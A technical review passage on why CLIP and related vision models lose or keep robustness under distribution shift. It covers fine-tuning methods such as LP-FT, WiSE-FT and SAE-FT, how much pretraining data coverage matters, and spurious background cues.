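In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found that a large zero-shot CLIP model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNetV2. The logit of 0.766 is 1.186. The line maps this to a logit of 0.604, or a predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy of 64.7%, so CLIP's effective robustness is 5.8 points. With a linear classifier fitted on ImageNet, the same model scored 85.2% on ImageNet and 75.8% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 75.5% on ImageNetV2, so only 0.3 points of effective robustness remain. ImageNetV2 accuracy rose by more than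 five points, but a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have done about as well.

### Fitting a new readout

In CLIP's original evaluation, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven datasets with distribution shifts fell slightly.

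Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), 3.8 on ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard network misclassifies). It barely changed on two collections of video frames.

The encoder stayed frozen, so these losses come entirely from the readout, and putting back the zero-shot readout would restore the old accuracy exactly. But part of the zero-shot readout's advantage is that its labels can be changed to suit each collection. One video collection has the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so a classifier fitted on ImageNet has to combine its scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. CLIP's text network can use the word "person" directly. Writing a separate zero-shot classifier for each collection raised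 average effective robustness by five points, mostly because of large gains on a few collections.

Effective robustness faded gradually as Radford and colleagues fitted the classifier on more images. With 16 labelled images per class, it matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was already less robust. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, offer a simple model that may help explain this. Suppose a class's images scatter around an unknown average with variance $\sigma^2$, and the vector for the class name misses that average with variance $\tau^2$. Given $n$ images with average $\bar{x}$ and a name with vector $t$, the best estimate of the class average is

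$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\bar{x} + \kappa t}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The class name therefore counts as $\kappa$ extra images, or about four for CLIP. With 1,000 photographs per class, the name has a weight of 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. That is sensible if all future images are similar photographs. But a thousand photographs of lemons provide little information about drawings of lemons, while CLIP learned the word "lemon" from many kinds of image. A readout fitted on ImageNet may lose robustness because the name has almost no influence on it.

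### How effective robustness fades during training

The same loss of robustness occurs in models that never learned from text. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet that Google had pretrained on JFT, its internal collection of 300 million labelled images. They measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. It peaked partway through fine-tuning and had vanished on ImageNetV2 by the end, even though accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 kept rising. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

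At the peak, the pretrained networks made unusual predictions. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, but the best pretrained network got 237 of these right, about a tenth. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

Andreassen and colleagues found that helping a network remember its original task did not preserve its effective robustness during fine-tuning. To test whether forgetting causes the loss, they took a small network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell only to 63%, but effective robustness was no higher than without them. Varying the difficulty of the training images over time didn't preserve robustness either.

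Models sometimes keep some of their robustness. One of the JFT networks still had some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at the end of training. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) similarly reports that CLIP models with various architectures became less robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet but remained significantly more robust than standard models across five distribution shifts.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

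Fine-tuning the whole network can also change the representation. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this can hurt accuracy under shift, using a network with two linear layers. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$. The readout, or head, is a vector $v$, so the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. For one training example with correct answer $y$, the squared error has the gradient

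$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top Bx-y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top.$$

In this formula, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error. A new head with random weights makes large errors, so training makes large updates to the encoder before the head has learned to use the existing features. Every update is also a multiple of $x^\top$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x^\top u=0$ and $Bu$ never changes. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data spans. The head adapts to these changed features, so it may fit poorly in the other directions, where the features haven't changed.

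For example, suppose the correct answer is $y=x_1+x_2$ and pretraining has already produced the perfect feature $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. The head only has to multiply this feature by $v=1$. In the fine-tuning data, however, $x_2$ is always zero.

A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns $v=1$, which gives the right answer everywhere. Fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes both $v$ and $b_1$ but leaves $b_2$ at 1. With very small training steps, $v$ changes in proportion to $b_1$, and $b_1$ changes in proportion to $v$, with the same multiplier, so $v^2-b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $-1$. Training stops when $vb_1=1$, at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. The final prediction, $x_1+0.79x_2$, is correct on the training data but 21% too small in the direction missing from that data. If the head starts at 2 instead, the prediction becomes $x_1+1.82x_2$.

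Stopping early does not help in this example, because $v$ never passes through the correct value of 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their linear model. If the pretrained features are perfect and the shifted data includes directions missing from training, a linear probe has no error under shift, while fine-tuning from a random head has some error at every point in training. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has an advantage on the original distribution because, unlike a probe, it can adjust the features to fit the training data.

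### Probing first and fine-tuning second

The example also suggests a remedy, which is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune the whole model. If the head starts at the probe's solution, $v=1$, the training error is already zero, so the encoder receives no gradient. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning. They compared it with linear probing alone and fine-tuning alone on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP and several other pretrained models.

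| Method | Average accuracy, original distributions | Average accuracy, ten shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three of the shifts account for most of the difference between probing and fine-tuning. On DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, fine-tuning scored 55.5% and probing scored 79.7%. Probing was also ahead by about 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning scored higher on the two datasets designed to closely resemble the training data, with a lead of 9.6 points on one of them, a recreated version of CIFAR-10.

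Kumar and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. Even when they used the shifted test images to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images 0.0167. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but the gap is much smaller than in the linear model, where features in unseen directions do not move at all. The result for LP-FT is clearer. It moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far, mostly preserving the original representation while making small improvements to it.

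Linear probing is not always more robust than full fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest robustness to other domains, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theory, which predicts an advantage for probing only if the pretrained features suit both the old and the new images. In their experiments, fine-tuning could also do better on new kinds of images when the pretrained features were worse.

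LP-FT can also fail when the pretrained network lacks a useful feature. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a task that depends on $m+1$ features when pretraining has taught the network only $m$ of them. A probe fitted to this network gives the existing features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. LP-FT starts fine-tuning from those weights and does not reach zero test error in this setting.

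Their alternative trains the head so much faster than the encoder that the head is always the best one for the current features. The hidden unit for the missing feature starts with tiny random weights. Each unit's direction then changes at a rate proportional to $1/\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|$ is the size of its weights, so the tiny unit learns the new feature while the others barely move. The number of examples required grows in proportion to the input's dimension and does not depend on $m$. That many examples are not enough for a network that starts from random weights. The proof assumes idealised conditions, including perpendicular features and an infinitely faster head, but it shows that fine-tuning can preserve old features and add a new one.

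### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

A random head cannot be the only cause of lost robustness. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot readout, which already worked well, and average accuracy on five shifts still fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, is to keep a copy of the zero-shot model and average the weights of the two:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

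The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when you know nothing about the shift. The mixed model is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. The table shows their results for the large CLIP model, along with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, calculated from the fitted line.

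| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 5.8 |
| New linear classifier | 85.2% | 72.6% | 75.8% | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, classifier only | 83.7% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 2.8 |
| WiSE-FT, all layers | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 1.8 |

Averaging all the layers recovered the accuracy under shift that fine-tuning had lost and raised it to 3.5 points above the zero-shot model's. It also slightly improved ImageNet accuracy. However, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed below the zero-shot level, because the model's much higher ImageNet accuracy raises the accuracy expected of it on ImageNetV2.

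When only the classifier changes, averaging the zero-shot and fitted weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier tends to have a larger margin between its top two scores on shifted images, while the fitted classifier has a larger margin on ImageNet. When the two disagree, the average therefore tends to match the prediction of the classifier better suited to the image. Both classifiers use the same encoder, so the gain in this case comes entirely from a better readout of its features.

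Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why averaging every layer works. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually produces one that performs no better than chance. But the fine-tuned network starts from CLIP's weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The method also doesn't show that the fine-tuned network still held the lost features, because WiSE-FT takes them from the saved copy of the original CLIP.

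Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$, changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under distribution shift by up to 8 points. A developer who tests only on ImageNet could easily choose the less robust setting.

The results are less favourable for smaller models. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives figures for CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP:

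| Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% |

WiSE-FT improved accuracy on ImageNetV2 and sketches. On the last two collections, it recovered most of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning but remained below zero-shot CLIP. Three other robust fine-tuning methods had lower average accuracy than WiSE-FT across ImageNetV2, Sketch and ImageNet-R. Every model in the comparison had almost zero accuracy under adversarial perturbation.

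How much WiSE-FT helps may also depend on how good the zero-shot model is. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT improved every fine-tuning method on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but made them worse on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs on which zero-shot CLIP is weak. However, Wortsman and colleagues found a gain of 6.2 points on iWildCam, so the evidence there is mixed.

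### What happens to CLIP's original features

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, looked more directly at how fine-tuning changes the encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on zero-shot CLIP. This small network learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each representation from only a few of them. They then applied the same dictionary to fine-tuned versions of CLIP. They also measured how closely the geometry of each version's representations matched the original's, with 1 as the highest score.

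Standard fine-tuning reduced the similarity to 0.40 and preserved only 19% of the original dictionary features. WiSE-FT raised these figures to 0.83 and 43%. Reconstructing the fine-tuned representations from the original dictionary gave worse results than replacing them all with zeros, so fine-tuning had changed much more than the readout.

Still, the 19% does not show that the other features were gone, because a dictionary made for one representation can fail on another that contains the same information along different directions. Testing whether the features survived would require training new probes on the fine-tuned encoder. The information did largely survive in a related case, which Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Mai and colleagues found that when models were fine-tuned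 on only some of their classes, accuracy on the missing classes dropped mainly because the models' scores for those classes were badly calibrated. Adjusting the scores afterwards recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Morelli and colleagues developed SAE-FT to prevent this change. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to an image's representation that the dictionary cannot express, and it penalises activating dictionary features that were inactive for that image in the original model. For example, to distinguish a fire engine from a pickup truck, the encoder can strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint" but is discouraged from adding features that were not active. The method matches or exceeds the best earlier results on ImageNet and its shifted versions, which suggests that much of what fine-tuning needs to do is reweight features CLIP already has.

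The dictionary may not be essential, because a simpler penalty on the squared distance between the old and new representations recovered most of the robustness. This penalty kept the similarity score at 1.00 and preserved 67% of the dictionary features. Both the dictionary method and the simpler penalty preserve robustness during training, whereas WiSE-FT restores it afterwards.

### When more pretraining data leads to larger losses

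Hwang and colleagues found that the models with the broadest pretraining kept the least robustness after fine-tuning. Their benchmark uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on each variant in turn and tested it on the other seven. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four models with the same architecture, each pretrained on a different collection. All four had also trained on ImageNet before the experiment.

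| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | OpenAI's CLIP data (400 million) | LAION-2B (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |

The two models with the most pretraining data had the highest average accuracy on the shifted images before fine-tuning and the lowest afterward. LP-FT hardly helped them. Their heads had already learned ImageNet's classes, so starting from a poor head is unlikely to explain the collapse. WiSE-FT recovered about half of the lost accuracy, while linear probing avoided nearly all of the drop by leaving the encoder unchanged.

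The pattern also appeared in CLIP models that had not trained on ImageNet first. With a smaller architecture, the average drop in accuracy from fine-tuning was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after 2 billion. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the model pretrained on 2 billion images on photographs of cars, its average accuracy on the eight ImageNet variants fell from 48.7% to 4.8%.

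However, most of the collapse depends on the training setup. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to AdamW, another common optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The losses were much smaller, but the two models with the most pretraining data were still the least robust. The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. A LAION-2B model lost accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images when it trained on only a few ImageNet photographs per class.

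Hwang and colleagues could not trace the cause to one part of the network. The largest unexpected change was in a layer of the sixth block, but freezing that layer increased the loss to 50.1 points. They suggest that the size of the pretraining dataset contributes to the collapse but do not have a full explanation.

### Leaving a modern encoder frozen

If the encoder is good enough, a developer may not need to fine-tune it. Bensaid and colleagues tested this on eleven standard image datasets, with 16 labelled images per class, using a simple linear probe that treats each class name as an additional training example. The probe reached 81.4% on CLIP's features, below the best methods designed specifically for CLIP. It reached 91.4%, ahead of every previously published result, on the features of PE-Core-L, a newer model that also learned from images and text.

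More elaborate methods did no better than this probe on the same PE-Core-L features. Most of the gain over CLIP therefore comes from what the newer encoder learned in pretraining. DINOv3, which was trained on images without text, reached 86.2% with a plain linear probe. These eleven datasets mainly test how well a model learns a task from a few examples.

Frozen encoders have also become more robust to distribution shift. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for linear probes fitted on ImageNet and tested on shifted versions of it. DINOv3 beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet. Both encoders were frozen and had the same kind of readout, so the new pretraining must have made more robust features available to a linear readout.

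Even with DINOv3, a standard probe uses the features poorly. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests whether classifiers recognise objects outside their usual surroundings. A standard probe on DINOv3 was 23.9 points less accurate on objects in atypical settings than in typical ones. The gap was 21.5 points for DINOv2 and 19.3 for the original DINO, so better encoders had not reduced it.

Adding training images with objects pasted into other scenes narrowed DINOv3's gap to 6.0 points, even though only the linear classifier was retrained. About three quarters of the original gap therefore came from the classifier. The rest may come from associations between objects and settings that a linear classifier can't separate in the frozen representation. In the fine-tuning experiments, which trained the whole network, the same kind of images brought the gap to −0.8 points.

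## Does CLIP's robustness go beyond what its training data covered?

Zero-shot CLIP is highly accurate on sketches, paintings and odd viewpoints, but this may not show that its features work on images unlike its training data, which includes many sketches and paintings. Tests that are new to a model trained only on ImageNet's photographs may not be new to CLIP. If CLIP recognises sketches mainly because it trained on sketches, there is much less reason to expect robust features for kinds of images that its data lacked.

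### Data, captions or training objective

CLIP differs from standard ImageNet models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* and compared the models' effective robustness. To isolate the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one network on these images and their text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most kinds of shifted images, the two were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

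They also tried the reverse, training without a language model on a collection of 15 million Flickr images that does make CLIP models more robust. They first trained a network on the images alone to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, so it was about as robust.

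Other explanations for CLIP's robustness did no better. Several training methods with objectives similar to CLIP's gave little or no effective robustness when applied to ImageNet. Changing the wording of CLIP's class descriptions improved effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

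The choice of images matters much more. *Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 architecture. Average effective robustness was 21 points with OpenAI's data, 14 with a collection of 12 million images and 7 with the 15 million Flickr images. These results don't show whether varied data teaches generally useful features or simply contains the kinds of images that appear in the tests.

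### Removing images that resemble the tests

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that were nearly identical to images in its training data, but only 35% of those least similar to it.

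To find out how much this overlap mattered, they measured the similarity $s$ between two images by the angle between their CLIP vectors. For every test sketch $t$, they removed each training image $x$ for which

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x').$$

This step removed 8.3 million of the 201 million training images, so that no remaining image was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch, down from 50.2%. A standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the removed images explain only about five points of CLIP's 36-point lead over the standard model.

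This result rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but not broader coverage. Removing sketches that resemble a test sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of cats, chairs and cars, from which CLIP can learn how sketches depict objects.

### Removing whole visual styles

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed renditions of every kind from the training data, including sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers on these labels. They kept only images that the photograph classifier accepted, at a threshold where 98% of accepted images were photographs. This left 57 million images. Using the same classifiers, they found that the pruned dataset from 2023 still contained at least 11 million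 renditions.

They then trained CLIP models on three datasets of 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned collections of photographs and renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. Models trained only on photographs consistently had about 40% of the usual accuracy on most collections of renditions, with training sets ranging from 4 million to 57 million images.

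Training on a style therefore explains much, but not all, of CLIP's success with it. An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The photograph-only models were also as robust as ordinary CLIP models on shifted photographs, including those of objects from unusual viewpoints. That may be because web photographs already include such viewpoints and the filter did not remove them.

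### Combining familiar objects with familiar styles

The results of the two filtering experiments are compatible if CLIP can combine a style learned from some objects with its knowledge of others. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training CLIP models on photographs of every test class, plus selected images in other styles. They then had the models classify sketches from a fixed set of classes. The other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and "quickdraw" doodles.

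| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside the possible answers | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside the possible answers | 36.9% |
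| Four other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Even without any added sketches, variety closed about 40% of the gap to the model trained on sketches of the test classes. Adding sketches of unrelated classes closed about 70% of it. But adding sketches of other classes that were among the possible answers slightly reduced accuracy. The model may learn that sketches only show classes it has seen sketched, and so choose one of those.

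Kempf and colleagues suggest that combining styles and objects could explain why CLIP did so well after the 2023 pruning. They trained their own models on far less data than LAION contains, with base collections of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images. They found that more varied training data made ordinary classifiers more robust, but still less robust than CLIP. This partly conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that language adds no robustness, and richer captions may explain the difference.

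Models almost completely failed to recognise doodles of classes they had seen only in other styles. A model trained on doodles of some classes correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the others, even though it had seen the others as photographs and in four other styles. Using captions that did not mention the style brought the final vectors for doodles closer to those for other images, but accuracy on doodles of the other classes was still only 0.7%. In the network's intermediate layers, doodles shared fewer important neurons with other styles. The model may have learned a separate way of processing doodles that worked only for the classes it had seen as doodles.

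### Where CLIP's robust features came from

These experiments suggest that CLIP acquired many of its robust features from particular kinds of pretraining images. This helps explain how fine-tuning can lose them, since training on photographs does little to preserve what a model learned from drawings. The experiments also fit Hwang and colleagues' finding that models with the broadest pretraining lost the most robustness, since those models had more of it to lose.

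The same evidence weakens the case that a large pretrained model already has robust features for untested conditions. For example, a model's success on sketches is weak evidence that it will work on images from an unfamiliar medical scanner, unless the pretraining data included similar images or the scanner's images share enough features with familiar ones.

The filtering experiments measured zero-shot accuracy, so they do not prove that the features were absent. A CLIP model trained only on photographs might encode more about sketches than its zero-shot classifier uses. Fitting a linear probe on sketches would test this directly. The results for doodles, at least, suggest a problem deeper in the network, because bringing the final vectors closer together did not help.

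### Photographs that mislead CLIP

Broad data can also teach misleading cues of its own. Standard tests such as ImageNet-A mostly look for the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
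2. They removed unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand.
3. They ran a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds.
4. They put photographs with the most favourable background in an easy group, and those with the least favourable in a hard group.

The result covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The selection model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% against trees.

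Other CLIP models had the same weakness. The last column of the table below, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results, gives the odds of a correct answer on easy photographs divided by the odds on hard ones.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
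| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered for quality) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data reduce reliance on spurious features, while more data alone does not. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs supports this when measured in percentage points, but the odds ratio hardly changes except for the largest model. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from higher accuracy on both easy and hard photographs.

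They also found that ImageNet models were more robust than CLIP on this test. The way they chose the photographs favours ImageNet models, just as ImageNet-A puts them at a disadvantage. The result shows that CLIP isn't always more robust, but it doesn't show that ImageNet models are more robust in general. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers were, on a test that included 50 previously known dataset artefacts.

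The backgrounds may not cause the whole gap, either. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked different regions of each image inside CLIP to see which most affected its answer. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of easy photographs and 46.6% of hard ones, and they attributed 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. Background errors therefore rose from about 2.0% to 3.4% of photographs, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise reports that isolating the animal left the gap nearly unchanged for two strong CLIP models, at about 10 and 6 points. Hard photographs may also show animals in more difficult poses or farther away.

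Still, Agarwal and colleagues' method could undercount the background's influence. If CLIP relies mainly on the animal but can't distinguish a jaguar from a cheetah, the background can determine which label it gives, even though the method attributes the error to the animal.

### Newer encoders

For a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings. A standard CLIP model was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the edited images than on the originals. The drop was close to zero for a few classes and over 50 points for others. The editing probably didn't damage the objects much, since people rated how well it preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5 in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*.

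Newer models did better, mostly by making fewer errors other than background errors. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 52.2% of the edited images correctly, while a version of Google's newer SigLIP 2 with the same architecture and higher-resolution input reached 64.1%. But background errors affected about 7% of images for both models, because their share of all errors rose from 15.6% to 19.8%. A much larger model trained on filtered data reached 65.2% and made background errors on about 5.5% of images. Images in which the object had been shrunk were harder for all 18 models tested, and SigLIP 2's accuracy on them fell to 37.8%.

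Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, also found SigLIP 2 the most robust in nearly all their image-classification tests, which included ImageNet-A, photographs with misleading text labels, and generated images of animals in confusing scenes. They suggest that more diverse or better-targeted training data may be the reason, which would fit the coverage explanation. But they compared finished models that also differ in architecture and training objective. Separating these causes would require retraining SigLIP 2 on filtered data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with CLIP.

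## What do studies of individual features inside vision models show?

Researchers have looked for the features that make one model handle unusual images better than another. They use probes to find out what a model represents and interventions to find out what it uses. Comparing finished models can show which one handles unusual images better, but not which features are responsible.

### Outlier features in robust CLIP models

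Crabbé and colleagues compared the representations of robust and less robust image models. In the robust CLIP models, a few entries of the image vector were far larger than the rest. Researchers call these entries outlier features and detect them with a measure called kurtosis:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

Here $h_1,\dots,h_d$ are the entries of one image's vector, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. Kurtosis is about 3 if the entries follow a normal distribution, and a few very large entries make it much higher. The table shows kurtosis and effective robustness for some of the models, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

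| CLIP model and pretraining data | Kurtosis, zero-shot | Kurtosis, fine-tuned | Effective robustness, zero-shot | Effective robustness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 81.0 | 3.4 | 31 | 14 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 74.6 | 3.1 | 24 | 10 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 12.1 | 3.2 | 27 | 12 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 73.6 | 4.6 | 21 | 8 |
| ResNet-50, 15 million Flickr images | 8.0 | 3.9 | 7 | 1 |

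Networks with the same architectures trained only on ImageNet had a kurtosis of 2.9 to 4.2 and at most 2 points of effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP*, the revised version of the same paper, added the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet's images and their original captions. Those models are not robust and have no outlier features.

Outlier features are therefore only a rough sign of robustness. The two ViT-B/32 models have very different kurtosis, and the one with the lower value is slightly more robust. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 has no outlier features but keeps 14 points of effective robustness. Kurtosis also depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the image vectors and the readout together would change it without changing any predictions. Large entries therefore can't be what makes a model robust. *Interpreting CLIP* suggests that large, diverse pretraining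 data produces both the outliers and the robustness.

Crabbé and colleagues also ranked the directions in CLIP's representation by how much weight the readout gave them, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. Removing 80% of the directions hardly changed accuracy or effective robustness, so they concluded that the remaining 20% explained the robustness. But *Interpreting CLIP* repeated the test on fine-tuned models and on models trained only on ImageNet, and those models could also lose 80% of their directions with little effect. These results are causal evidence that ImageNet classification needs few directions, whether or not the model is robust. They don't show that the other directions hold nothing useful, because the procedure removes the directions that the readout already uses least, which is where one would look for an underused feature.

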